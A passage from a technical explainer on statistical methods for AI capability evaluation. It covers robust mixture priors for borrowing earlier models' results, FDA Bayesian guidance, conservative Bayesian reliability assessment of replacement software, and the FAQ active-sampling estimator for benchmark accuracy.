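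The correction works when there are many labelled cases. If the correction sample is about as large as the sample for the final analysis, the remaining bias is generally of the same order as the random error. An evaluator with ten trials of the new model would have to use some of them to correct the old results, and would gain little.

### Fourteen successes in twenty, with a robust mixture

A robust mixture based on the older model's 14 successes in 20 trials combines the full-weight prior, Beta(15, 7), with the flat prior. The ten new trials and the 95% rule stay the same. The next table shows the weight on the old results after the new model succeeds in two, five or eight of its ten trials.

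| Initial weight on old results | After 2 of 10 | After 5 of 10 | After 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 13% | 20% |
| 50% | 8% | 57% | 69% |
| 90% | 45% | 92% | 95% |

The guard works well against a severe conflict. After two successes in ten, full borrowing would give a 64% probability that the new model is above the threshold, while the mixture with an initial weight of 50% gives 8%.

The mixture works badly when the new model is right at the threshold. Suppose it succeeds in five of ten trials, exactly what one would expect from a model at 50%. Five successes have a probability of 12% under the old results and 9% under the flat prior, which spreads its probability evenly over all 11 possible counts. They are therefore mild evidence for the old results, whose weight rises from 50% to 57%. The mixture then gives a 74% probability that the model is above the threshold.

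The initial weight affects the verdict only through the number of successes the evaluator requires:

| Initial weight on old results | Successes needed in 10 | Power at a 70% rate | False certification at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 42% | 8 | 38% | 5.5% |
| 43% to 88% | 7 | 65% | 17% |
| 89% or more | 6 | 85% | 38% |

An initial weight of 10%, the default in Alt and colleagues' software, does not change the verdict here. A weight of 50% gives the same cutoff as counting each old trial as half a trial. The mixture still gives a better estimate than the half-weight prior after a severe conflict, but a model with two successes would fail under either prior.

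The mixture also reduces false rule-outs. If an older model succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials, an evaluator who borrowed fully from that result would rule out a new model with a true rate of 70% in 4.7% of evaluations. With a mixture at 50%, the evaluator would rule it out only after three or fewer successes, which happens in 1.1% of evaluations.

The vague component needs to be chosen as carefully as the weight, because making it vaguer can increase borrowing. A component that spreads its probability over more extreme values predicts ordinary results less well. Alt and colleagues' default uninformative prior is a normal distribution on the log-odds with a standard deviation of 10, which puts most of its probability on success rates very close to 0 or 100%. If it replaced the flat prior in the mixture with an initial weight of 50%, two successes in ten would leave 25% of the weight on the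 old results instead of 8%. Five successes in ten would raise the weight on the old results to 88%.

### Strict error control removes the gain

In 2020, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues set out the main objection to borrowing. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, strictly controlling the type I error rate essentially eliminates the gain in power that was the reason to borrow.

For a single success rate, each additional success raises the posterior probability that the rate is above the threshold. This holds under any prior that the evaluator fixes in advance, including a robust mixture, so the prior only determines the cutoff on new successes. The ordinary test without a prior also uses a cutoff on successes. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false certification rate has more power than that cutoff.

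For the mixture with an initial weight of 50%, raising the required posterior probability from 95% to 96% moves the cutoff from seven successes back to eight, the same cutoff as in the test without a prior. Some newer methods choose the weight by comparing the old and new results directly, so the prior depends on the new data. The objection still applies to them, because the lemma covers every way of turning ten results into a verdict.

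Supporters of borrowing can again reply that the error rate should be averaged over plausible success rates. The mixture with an initial weight of 50% puts about 27% of its probability on success rates of 50% or lower. The rule that requires seven successes issues a false certificate 3.4% of the time on average over those rates, compared with 17% at the threshold. Only 1.9% of all certificates would be false.

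These averages are low partly because many of the imagined models are far below the threshold and almost never pass. If developers tend to submit models just below the threshold, the real rate will be closer to 17%. Ten trials are also too few to test the prior, as the weak conflict check shows.

A more transparent reply is to accept a higher false certification rate, state it and cap it. An evaluator who caps the rate at 20% for a model at the threshold could use any initial weight up to 88%, and would gain 27 percentage points of power over the test that requires eight successes. Anyone reading the certificate would know that a model at 50% passes 17% of the time. The evaluator could have chosen a cutoff of seven without any old results, so the old results serve as a reason to tolerate more error for this particular model. That reason is stronger for a minor update than for a new generation,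 and stronger when a mistaken certificate does little harm.

An evaluator could instead run more trials and use no prior. Running 25 trials and requiring 17 successes gives 68% power and a false certification rate of 5.4%. In this example, borrowing with a mixture at 50% therefore saves about 15 runs but triples the risk of certifying a model at the threshold.

### What the FDA accepts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved towards accepting Bayesian methods, including borrowing. Guidance from 2022, which Chen and colleagues quote, already allowed companies to include data from previous trials and give it less weight than current data. In January 2026 the agency published a draft on Bayesian methods, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft does not bind companies, and Chen and colleagues still cited it as a draft in September.

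The draft focuses on primary inference, the main analysis that supports a claim that a drug is safe and effective. Companies can also use Bayesian calculations to decide when to look at interim results or to choose doses for later trials. The draft's examples include borrowing information from earlier trials and between groups of patients within a trial, according to a one-page summary, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). The draft also makes recommendations on success criteria and on how to evaluate a trial's operating characteristics, including its error rates and power.

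The FDA still requires companies to justify how they use prior data and to show that doing so will not bias the results, according to *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. An AI evaluator could meet a similar standard by fixing the prior, its weight and the cutoff before the first new trial, and by publishing the false certification rate at the threshold. Showing that the prior data does not bias the results would be harder, because the bias depends on how much the new model differs from the old one.

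When it announced the draft, the FDA said that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and diseases in children, where there are few patients to study. The case for accepting a higher error rate is strongest there, because a company may be unable to recruit more patients at any reasonable cost. AI evaluators can usually afford more runs. At AISI's price of $85 a run, the 15 runs that borrowing saved in the example would cost about $1,300.

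## Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Analysts who borrow data from an earlier drug trial have to judge how similar the two groups of patients are, but engineers who replace a safety-critical program often know that its developers tried to make the new version better. If the developers succeeded, the old program's record should help in assessing the new one.

Safety rules differ on how much a system's past operation counts as evidence for its replacement. The international standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system used under identical conditions. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the one before it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) formalized the claim "no worse than the existing system" in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* to find out what it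 can support.

The analysis covers systems that act only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a sensor detects danger. Each demand is a trial, and the failure probability is the chance that the system fails on a random demand. Assessors usually require such systems to complete testing without any failures.

### The least favourable prior

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full joint prior for the failure probabilities of both systems, and hardly anyone has the evidence to justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the analysis uses the least favourable of all the priors consistent with them. A robust mixture prior also guards against a bad prior, but the analyst still has to choose its components and weights.

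Let $x$ be the old system's failure probability and $y$ the new one's. The assessor has a distribution for $x$, based on the old system's record, and a probability $c$ that the new system is no worse:

$$P(y\le x)=c$$

The assessor states nothing else about $y$. If the new system then passes $n$ tests without a failure, its expected failure probability is

$$S=\frac{E[\,y(1-y)^n\,]}{E[(1-y)^n]}$$

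The method looks for the joint distribution that makes $S$ as large as the stated beliefs allow. The most damaging value of $y$ is

$$y^*=\frac{1+nS}{n+1}$$

The worst-case prior places the new system's failure probability at $y^*$, or as close to it as the beliefs allow. A system with a much higher failure probability would rarely pass all $n$ tests, and one with a much lower probability would do little harm.

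Before testing starts, doubt about whether the new system is no worse than the old one greatly raises the worst-case expected failure probability. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails on exactly 0.1% of demands and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure probability is then about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and if it is, it might fail every time.

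### How many tests the old record saves

In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's failure probability has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, which averages about 100 failures per 100,000 demands. The next table gives the new system's worst-case expected failures per 100,000 demands.

| Clean tests of the new system | Certain that it is no worse | 90% sure that it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
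| 1,000 | 50 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.6 |

If the assessor is 90% confident that the new system is better than the old one, no amount of testing brings the figure below 8.6. The old system has a 10% chance of being better than that, and the worst-case prior puts all of the assessor's 10% doubt on those cases, so the new system is worse whenever the old one is that good. If the assessor were only 50% confident, the figure could never fall below the old system's median failure probability.

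Littlewood and colleagues compare these results with the classical zero-event formula at 99% confidence. For 2.6 failures per 100,000 demands, the formula requires about 175,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one needs 100,000, so using the old system's record appears to save 75,000 tests. For 11.4 failures per 100,000 demands, the formula requires about 40,400 tests, while an assessor who is 90% sure needs 100,000, or about 60,000 more.

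The comparison overstates the method's benefit because it sets an average against a 99% limit. A Beta(0.9, 900) prior carries about as much weight as 900 tests, so it can hardly replace 75,000. If we calculate a worst-case 99% limit instead, 100,000 tests without a failure support a claim of 8.7 failures per 100,000 demands, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. The classical 99% limit is lower, at 4.6, so the old record does not reduce the number of tests needed in this example.

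The example is more useful as a warning about convenient priors. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might think it cautious to use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one. After 100,000 tests without a failure, that prior gives an expected 0.9 failures per 100,000 demands, about a third of the worst-case figure.

The shortcut agrees with the worst case before testing but becomes optimistic as clean tests accumulate. It includes the possibility that the new system is as bad as the old one might have been, which clean tests quickly make unlikely. The worst-case prior replaces those very high failure probabilities with about 3.6 failures per 100,000, which is much harder to rule out.

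### When a better record lowers confidence

A long record can save a lot of testing. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extended the method to cover changes of environment as well as changes of software, and to use clean results from both situations. If there are $n_A$ clean trials in the old situation and $n_B$ in the new one, the probability of the combined record is

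$$L(x,y)=(1-x)^{n_A}(1-y)^{n_B}$$

They also changed the target from an expected failure probability to the worst-case confidence that $y$ is below a required limit.

In one example, a company has driven autonomous vehicles in one city and wants to deploy them in another. It wants 95% confidence that they cause at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the US. Before testing, it is 90% sure for each city that the vehicles meet a goal 100 times stricter. If it relied only on its belief about the second city, it would need to drive about 75 million miles there without a fatal event.

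Suppose the company is also 95% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for its vehicles than the first. The worst-case confidence after clean driving in both cities is

$$\frac{0.85\,L(g,g)}{0.85\,L(g,g)+0.05\,L(l,r)+0.05\,L(r,r)}$$

Here $g$ is the strict goal, $r$ is the required limit and $l$ is the lowest rate the company considers possible, one fatal event per quadrillion miles. The formula gives these requirements:

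| Clean miles in the first city | Clean miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Using the first city's record can cut the requirement by up to 58 million miles, but if that record is very short or very long, the requirement is higher than if the company had ignored it.

A short record lowers confidence that the vehicles are safe in the second city because of a 5% possibility that is missing from the formula, that the vehicles meet the strict goal in the second city but always fail in the first. The first clean mile rules this out, which removes some of the probability that the vehicles are safe in the second city. A very long record lowers confidence because of the term $L(l,r)$, which represents the case where the vehicles are almost perfect in the first city and just miss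 the requirement in the second. As the record grows, this case becomes the best explanation of the data that the stated beliefs allow.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removed both effects by strengthening one belief. Under "unconditional improvement", the assessor is 95% sure that the new situation is no worse, whatever the old failure probability is. An excellent old record then can't be evidence that the new system is inadequate.

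This stronger belief is reasonable when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor works as designed, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too. The belief is harder to defend when a different team uses better methods to write a replacement. Such methods produce better programs on average, but the old program may have been unusually good.

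Even under unconditional improvement, unlimited clean driving in the first city can raise confidence only to 95%, the strength of the belief itself, before the vehicles drive a mile in the second. The company needs no new miles if a regulator accepts 95%, but if the regulator requires 99%, the company needs about 167 million, compared with 242 million without the old record.

### Tests that may not be independent

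All these calculations assume that one result doesn't affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this too. They use a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability $\lambda$. The probability of $n$ clean tests is then

$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

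If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the tests are independent and the expression becomes $(1-x)^n$. If $\lambda$ is 1, every test repeats the first result. A program that fails on 10% of demands would then pass 100,000 tests in a row 90% of the time, so tests after the first would provide no further evidence.

The assessor states a probability that results are positively correlated, meaning that $\lambda$ is greater than $x$. If that probability is above zero, then as tests without failures accumulate, the worst-case confidence in the system rises at first and then falls towards zero. After enough tests, even a very good system would probably have failed once, so a flawless record starts to suggest that something is wrong with the tests. They may be too easy, or the software that checks the results may be missing failures.

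*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that a small doubt about whether tests are independent can have a large effect. For a system that cannot be fault-free, 100,000 independent tests without a failure support a 99% upper limit of 4.7 failures per 100,000 demands. If the assessor assigns a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the limit rises to failure on about 10% of demands, roughly 2,000 times higher.

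The damage is smaller if the program is simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Suppose the assessor is 70% sure of this and puts 5% probability on positive correlation. Confidence then never falls as clean tests accumulate, but it levels off at about 93%, because clean tests can't distinguish a perfect program from tests that always give the same result. A few failures can help, because a record with both failures and successes shows that the tests don't always give the same result. With enough further successes, confidence can then approach 100%, though this takes far more testing than if the tests were independent and all passed.

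### Whether worst-case priors are too pessimistic

A common objection to the method is that its worst-case priors describe beliefs nobody holds, such as that a nearly perfect record in one city makes a vehicle inadequate in the next. Salako and colleagues accept that readers will object to this belief, but point out that nothing the assessor stated rules it out. If a worst-case prior looks absurd, the assessor may have left out something the evidence supports or turned evidence into probabilities incorrectly. The prior may also be an extreme version of a plausible one, in which case the assessor can't dismiss it just because the conclusion is unwelcome.

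Unconditional improvement shows how this can work in practice. The prior was absurd because a belief was missing, and adding that belief made the old record more useful. But the assessor has to base such beliefs on the evidence. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever formulation gives the most favourable answer.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add that the method becomes less pessimistic as the assessor specifies the prior in more detail, with the worst case approaching the ordinary Bayesian result. They also stress that the least favourable prior for one claim about a system may be lenient for another. An evaluator therefore can't use a single "cautious" prior for both rule-ins and rule-outs.

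The objection still has some force, because in the 2020 example an assessor who is 90% sure of improvement needs more tests than the classical formula requires. The method is therefore often a poor way to plan an evaluation with few tests, but it is a good check on a favourable result. If an ordinary analysis gives much more confidence than the worst-case analysis does, the difference comes from assumptions that the assessor has yet to defend.

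The value of $c$ is also hard to find in practice. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which an assessor had put a number on "no worse", and they chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily. For bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since fixes are more likely to help than to harm.

### Ruling in and ruling out a successor

None of these papers applies the method to AI capability thresholds, so the rest of this section is an inference from their mathematics. The relevant belief is that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget.

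The belief that a successor is at least as capable as the older model can help show that the successor meets a threshold. Suppose the older model succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, which with a flat prior gives a 96% probability that its success rate is above the 50% threshold. Suppose also that the evaluator is 95% sure that the successor is at least as capable. If both are true, the successor is above the threshold too. The chance that at least one is false is no more than 4% plus 5%, so the evaluator can be at least 91% confident before running any trials on the successor.

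More trials of the older model could raise this guaranteed minimum to 95% but no further. An evaluator who accepted 91% as sufficient would certify every such successor, including one with a true success rate of exactly 50%.

The belief that a successor is at least as capable as the older model gives almost no support for ruling out that the successor meets a capability threshold. Suppose the older model succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, so that there is a 96% probability that its success rate is below 50%. The belief sets a lower limit on the successor's success rate but no upper limit, so it is as consistent with a successor that always succeeds as with one that has hardly improved.

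The guaranteed confidence that the successor is below 50% is only about 1%, and it comes entirely from the evaluator's 5% doubt that the successor is at least as capable as the old model. If the evaluator becomes 99% sure, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. An old model's low score is weaker evidence about its successor when models improve faster and more reliably.

To use that score for a rule-out, an evaluator needs a belief about the largest plausible improvement. If the threshold is 50% and the older model's success rate is known to be 30%, an evaluator who is 90% sure that an update adds no more than 15 points can be 90% confident that the successor is below the threshold. But such a belief is hard to defend after the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range. Without one, the evaluator has to test the successor directly. If the successor's true rate is also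 30%, that takes 37 runs with at most 13 successes, the mirror image of the rule-in design. For much rarer behaviour, the zero-event bound sets the minimum number of runs.

An older model's low score can be evidence about a new version if the change could not have raised the score. If developers add a filter that can only block answers, the new system should produce harmful answers only where the old one did. Clean results from the old system therefore support a rule-out for the new one, as they do for a reactor with an extra safety monitor. Similarly, if a strong model is below a threshold, a compressed copy that is no more capable should be below it too. In both cases the evaluator must be sure that nothing else changed, because the old results support neither conclusion if developers release a new filter together with a more capable model.

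The software method works best when no trials fail, but the model in the running example fails 30% of its trials. If the evaluator states only that the successor is probably at least as capable, the worst-case prior for a rule-in can put all of its above-threshold probability on a success rate of 100%. One failed trial then rules out that rate and reduces the worst-case confidence from 91% to zero. The evaluator can prevent this by also stating how much probability lies in narrower ranges of success rates, such as 60% to 80%, but each of those statements needs its own evidence.

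An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of new versions match or beat their predecessors needs 59 comparisons without an exception. With only 20, the evaluator could be 95% confident that at least 86% do. Each comparison would also need enough trials to show that the newer model was at least as good, and the past updates would have to resemble the next one.

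## Choosing benchmark questions from older models' answers

A worst-case prior protects against overconfidence, but the verdict still depends on what the assessor believes about the old system. Evaluators can also use older models' results to choose questions for a new model. If nearly every older model solved a question, the new one probably will too, so its answer is unlikely to change the estimate much. A question that some older models solved and others failed is usually more informative.

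*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) turns this idea into a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). The method is designed for evaluators who test many models on large question banks, which can be expensive. One evaluation on HELM, a broad suite of language benchmarks, can cost $9,337 in model access fees. FAQ estimates a model's accuracy on a fixed bank, meaning the share of the bank's questions the model would get right if it answered them all.

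### Predicting each answer

FAQ starts with a table of older models' right and wrong answers, which may have many gaps. It assigns a list of numbers $u_i$ to each model and a list $v_j$ to each question, and chooses them so that the following formula fits the table:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly})=\sigma(u_i\cdot v_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

One can think of the first list as a model's skills and the second as the skills a question requires. FAQ starts a new model's list at the average of the older models' lists, then updates it after every answer. If the new model solves several questions that only the older models strong in mathematics solved, its predicted success on similar questions rises.

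FAQ then draws the next question at random from the whole bank, with unequal probabilities. At first it favours questions whose answers should be most informative about the model's overall accuracy. Later it favours questions with uncertain predictions, drawing question $j$ with probability roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}$, where $\hat p_j$ is the predicted chance of success on that question. Wu and colleagues prove that this rule gives the most precise estimate if the predictions equal the true success probabilities. FAQ also makes some draws uniformly at random, typically 5%, so that every question keeps some chance of selection.

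### Removing the prediction's bias

After each draw, FAQ calculates an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole bank. If the bank has $N$ questions and draw $t$ selects question $I_t$ with probability $q_t(I_t)$, that estimate is

$$\phi_t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}}{N\,q_t(I_t)}$$

Here $z_{I_t}$ is 1 if the new model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the predictions are those made before the draw. The first term is the average prediction for the whole bank. The second term corrects that average by comparing the answer with its prediction. Dividing by $q_t(I_t)$ makes up for the uneven selection, since a question that FAQ draws half as often must count twice as much. The final estimate is the average of $\phi_t$ over all $n$ draws.

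Suppose a bank has five questions, and the new model would solve the first four and fail the fifth, so its true accuracy is 80%. The next table shows the estimate from a single draw under good and bad predictions. FAQ's uncertainty-based rule gives the same selection probabilities in both cases.

| Question | New model's answer | Chance of selection | Good prediction | Estimate after drawing it | Bad prediction | Estimate after drawing it |
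|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 15% | 90% | 73% | 10% | 160% |
| 2 | right | 15% | 90% | 73% | 10% | 160% |
| 3 | right | 25% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 25% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | wrong | 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% | −40% |

The good predictions average 60%. If FAQ draws the third question, which the model answers correctly despite a prediction of only 50%, the correction is 0.5 / (5 × 0.25), or 40 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 100%. The average of the five possible estimates, weighted by each question's chance of being drawn, is exactly 80%. It is also exactly 80% with the bad predictions, although they average 40%.

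This happens because the selection probabilities cancel out when one averages the correction over all the questions FAQ could have drawn:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_t(j)\,\frac{z_j-\hat p_j}{N\,q_t(j)}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_j-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j$$

Adding the average prediction leaves only the true accuracy. This holds even if the predictions are poor, as long as FAQ sets the predictions and selection probabilities before the next answer comes in and every question has a nonzero chance of selection.

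Bad predictions do increase the variance of a single estimate, which is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{(z_j-\hat p_j)^2}{q_t(j)}-\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}(z_j-\hat p_j)\right)^2\right]$$

In the example, the standard deviation of one estimate is 23 percentage points with the good predictions and 69 with the bad ones. It would be 40 points if the evaluator ignored the older models and drew questions uniformly. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, 10 draws with the good predictions are as precise as 30 uniform draws, while 10 draws with the bad predictions are only as precise as three or four uniform draws. FAQ would revise the bad predictions as answers came in, so its estimates would not stay this imprecise.

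A prior built on the same bad predictions would pull the estimate towards 40% and make the interval narrower. With FAQ, the interval widens instead, so the evaluator can see that more questions are needed.

### Results for 2,200 newer models

Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on records from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public collection of model results. They collected more than 4,400 models' answers to more than 21,500 questions and divided the questions into two suites. One was MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with about 12,000 questions. The other combined five benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction following, with about 9,600 questions. They trained the predictions on the older half of the models, then evaluated each newer model 100 times at each of ten budgets, from 2.5% to 25% of the questions.

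With complete records for the older models, one FAQ draw narrowed the interval as much as four to five uniform draws. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where 1,500 FAQ draws gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniform draws. FAQ's advantage over the best of several simpler methods was a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. Those methods also correct for bias, but they predict each answer only from the share of older models that solved the question. About half of FAQ's gain on a logarithmic scale therefore comes from knowing how hard each question is, which doesn't require a list of skills for every model.

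The gain depends on how well the older models predict the new one. The next table shows results on the second suite with a budget of 7.5%, or about 720 draws.

| Test | Uniform draws that one FAQ draw was worth |
|---|---|
| Quarter of new models with the best initial predictions | 5.4 |
| Quarter with the worst initial predictions | 2.6 |
| All new models, after removing the newest half of the older models | 3.6 |
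| New models from the Qwen2.5 family, after removing that family's older models | 3.3 |
| All new models, after reversing 5% of the old answers at random | 4.3 |

The gain shrinks much more when few old answers are available. With only 0.1% of them, FAQ had a small advantage at most budgets and none at the two largest. Wu and colleagues also applied FAQ to a science benchmark without any earlier results, using predictions from similarly worded MMLU-Pro questions. There, each question it drew gave at most as much information as 1.3 questions drawn uniformly at random.

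Coverage stayed close to the 95% target even when the predictions were poor. It ranged from 94.6% to 94.8% in the quarters shown in the first two rows and the two quarters between them. At the smallest budgets, it fell short of the target by less than one percentage point. Wu and colleagues also found no systematic drop in coverage for later releases or for models at particular levels of accuracy.

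These gains do not account for tuning FAQ's settings on held-out models, which may require new answers from those models. This tuning is easier to justify for a laboratory with hundreds of checkpoints than for an institute with one model to certify. FAQ can also draw the same question twice. When Wu and colleagues changed the method to exclude questions already drawn but kept the same formulas, coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets.

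### What the guarantee leaves out

The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but its 95% interval is only approximate, with coverage proven to approach 95% as the number of draws grows. The smallest budgets in the experiments were about 240 draws on one suite and 300 on the other, far more than the 37 runs in the running example.

With few draws, the interval can fail to account for a new skill. Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions and older models nearly always failed 900 of them, so the predicted chance of success is 0.1% on each of those and 50% on each of the other 100. The new model solves 50 of the 100, as expected, but also solves 90 of the 900 hard ones, so its accuracy is 14%. An evaluator makes 37 draws using the uncertainty rule with a 5% uniform share, and keeps the predictions fixed.

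The chance that none of those 90 questions is drawn is 23%. The estimate would then be around 5%, plus or minus about two points. If the capability threshold for this bank were 10%, the evaluator would then nearly always conclude that the model was below it, even though the model was above it. With 37 uniform draws, the chance of missing all 90 questions is only 3%. FAQ reduces this risk by drawing more evenly at the start and updating its predictions. With 240 draws, even the simplified version would miss all 90 only about once in 14,000 evaluations.

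A strict guarantee for a finite number of draws would avoid this problem, but the simplest one gives an interval too wide to use. With a 5% uniform share, a question may have only one twentieth of the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, so a single estimate can be off by about 20, or 2,000 percentage points. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound for such sequences, allows for an error that large at every draw. At 1,200 draws, the interval is plus or minus 157 percentage points, wider than the whole range from 0 to 100%. Narrowing it to plus or minus five points would take about 1.2 million draws. Wu and colleagues think sharper bounds may be possible but leave them to later work.

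When questions are drawn uniformly, the binomial distribution gives a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage. If a model gets 840 of 1,200 such questions right, the exact 95% interval is about 67% to 73%. If each FAQ draw were as informative as five uniform draws, FAQ's interval would be about 69% to 71%, but its coverage would be only approximate. An evaluator who has promised a maximum rate of false certification may prefer the wider, exact interval.

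FAQ is therefore most useful when the margin is small and the question bank is large. Certifying a model at 52% against a 50% threshold takes about 3,900 uniform draws at the usual error rates, and a fourfold gain would reduce that to fewer than 1,000. The running example needs only 37 runs, and the same gain would leave about nine, far too few for the normal approximation behind FAQ's interval.

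The interval also covers only the fixed question bank, so it leaves out the between-task variance that matters for claims about a wider family of tasks. Wu and colleagues think the method would suit agent benchmarks but did not test it on them, because collecting enough records would require much more computing infrastructure.

### A version that can stop at any time

FAQ fixes the number of draws in advance. Hsu and Shekhar use FAQ's predictions to build a confidence sequence, which lets the evaluator stop at any point. They compare two ways of accumulating evidence against each candidate accuracy $m$.

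The first is a bet on FAQ's single-draw estimate, $\phi_t$. Each answer multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1+\lambda(\phi_t-m)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The estimate is unbiased whatever the predictions are, so bad predictions slow the growth of wealth mainly by making the estimate noisier.

The second is a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the answer under FAQ's predictions by its probability under the closest set of predictions that average $m$. If FAQ's predictions are right, this accumulates evidence fastest. If they are wrong, the expected gain in log wealth per question can fall by as much as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For a question that the model solves 90% of the time but FAQ gives a 10% chance, the loss can reach 1.76. Rejecting a candidate accuracy requires a log wealth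 of about 3, so a few such questions can erase much of the accumulated evidence.

Uneven selection slows the betting method in another way. The gambler must never be able to lose more than everything, so the largest safe bet depends on the least likely question. If $h$ is the lowest selection probability in a bank of $N$ questions, the largest bet that the accuracy is above $m$ is

$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{1}{m+1/(Nh)}$$

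For a threshold of 50%, the largest bet the gambler can safely make is 0.67 if questions are selected uniformly, but 0.049 if the least likely question has one twentieth of the chance it would have under uniform selection. If the model's accuracy is 70%, a bet of 0.049 adds at most 0.0098 to the expected log wealth per question. Even with perfect predictions, the gambler would need at least 300 questions on average to reach the $20 required for a certificate, compared with about 32 runs when betting on plain successes and failures.

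This helps explain why Hsu and Shekhar sometimes got better results from uniform selection. Even when they gave the betting method the true success probabilities, it did much worse with targeted than with uniform selection.

The main experiments tested simulated new models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. The older models averaged 26% accuracy. The intervals narrowed more slowly for the three simulated models that differed most from the older ones, including one with 94% accuracy. No selection rule was best for every model, but betting with uniform selection was competitive in all five cases.

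Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary, and each setting had only 16 runs. They also checked a grid of 400 candidate accuracies, a shortcut that does not always preserve the guarantee. But the limit on safe bets follows from the mathematics, so an evaluator who needs to stop early has good reason to start with uniform selection.

### Predicting scores without a correction

Many methods for shortening benchmarks report the predicted score itself. Wu and colleagues found almost no earlier work of this kind whose guarantees hold when the prediction model is wrong. They name one exception, a simple corrected estimator that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt considered in 2025.

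One of the best-known methods, *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) reports that the method selects about 100 questions, roughly 1% of a benchmark, and predicts the full score with an error of about 2%. That error was measured on the models in the original tests, and it could be larger for a new model.

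Helm and colleagues use the text of older models' answers as well as their scores. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measure how much the models' answers differ, and place models with similar answers close together on a map. They then predict a new model's score from the scores of the models near it. When testing a model, they leave out all others from the same family.

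The next table gives the average error in percentage points on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The third column shows the error from guessing the older models' average score without asking the new model any questions.

| Benchmark | Questions answered | Average of older models | Score on the sample | Prediction from older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
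| LegalBench | 1 | 9.3 | 46.2 | 9.0 |
| LegalBench | 64 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| MATH | 1 | 23.4 | 35.3 | 14.7 |
| MATH | 16 | 23.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| MATH | 64 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

With one LegalBench question, the guess that uses no questions is almost as good as the prediction. Nearly all of the prediction's large apparent gain over the sample score therefore comes from the older models' average, which would be a poor guide to a model much better than they are.

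On MATH with 64 questions, the prediction is less accurate than the plain sample score. Going from 16 questions to 64 halves the sample score's error but reduces the prediction's error much less. Part of the prediction's error comes from differences between the new model and the old ones, and asking more questions doesn't reduce that part.

A follow-up paper, *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), compares answers to similar questions as well as identical ones, so the older models need not have taken the same test. With one question per task on 18 HELM tasks, the new method's average error was 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the sample score. With eight questions per task, the sample score was more accurate, with an error of 9.2 points against 10.9. Combining the new method with other predictions reduced the error to 7.3. On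 a second suite with 16 tasks, the new method was more accurate than the sample score at both sample sizes.

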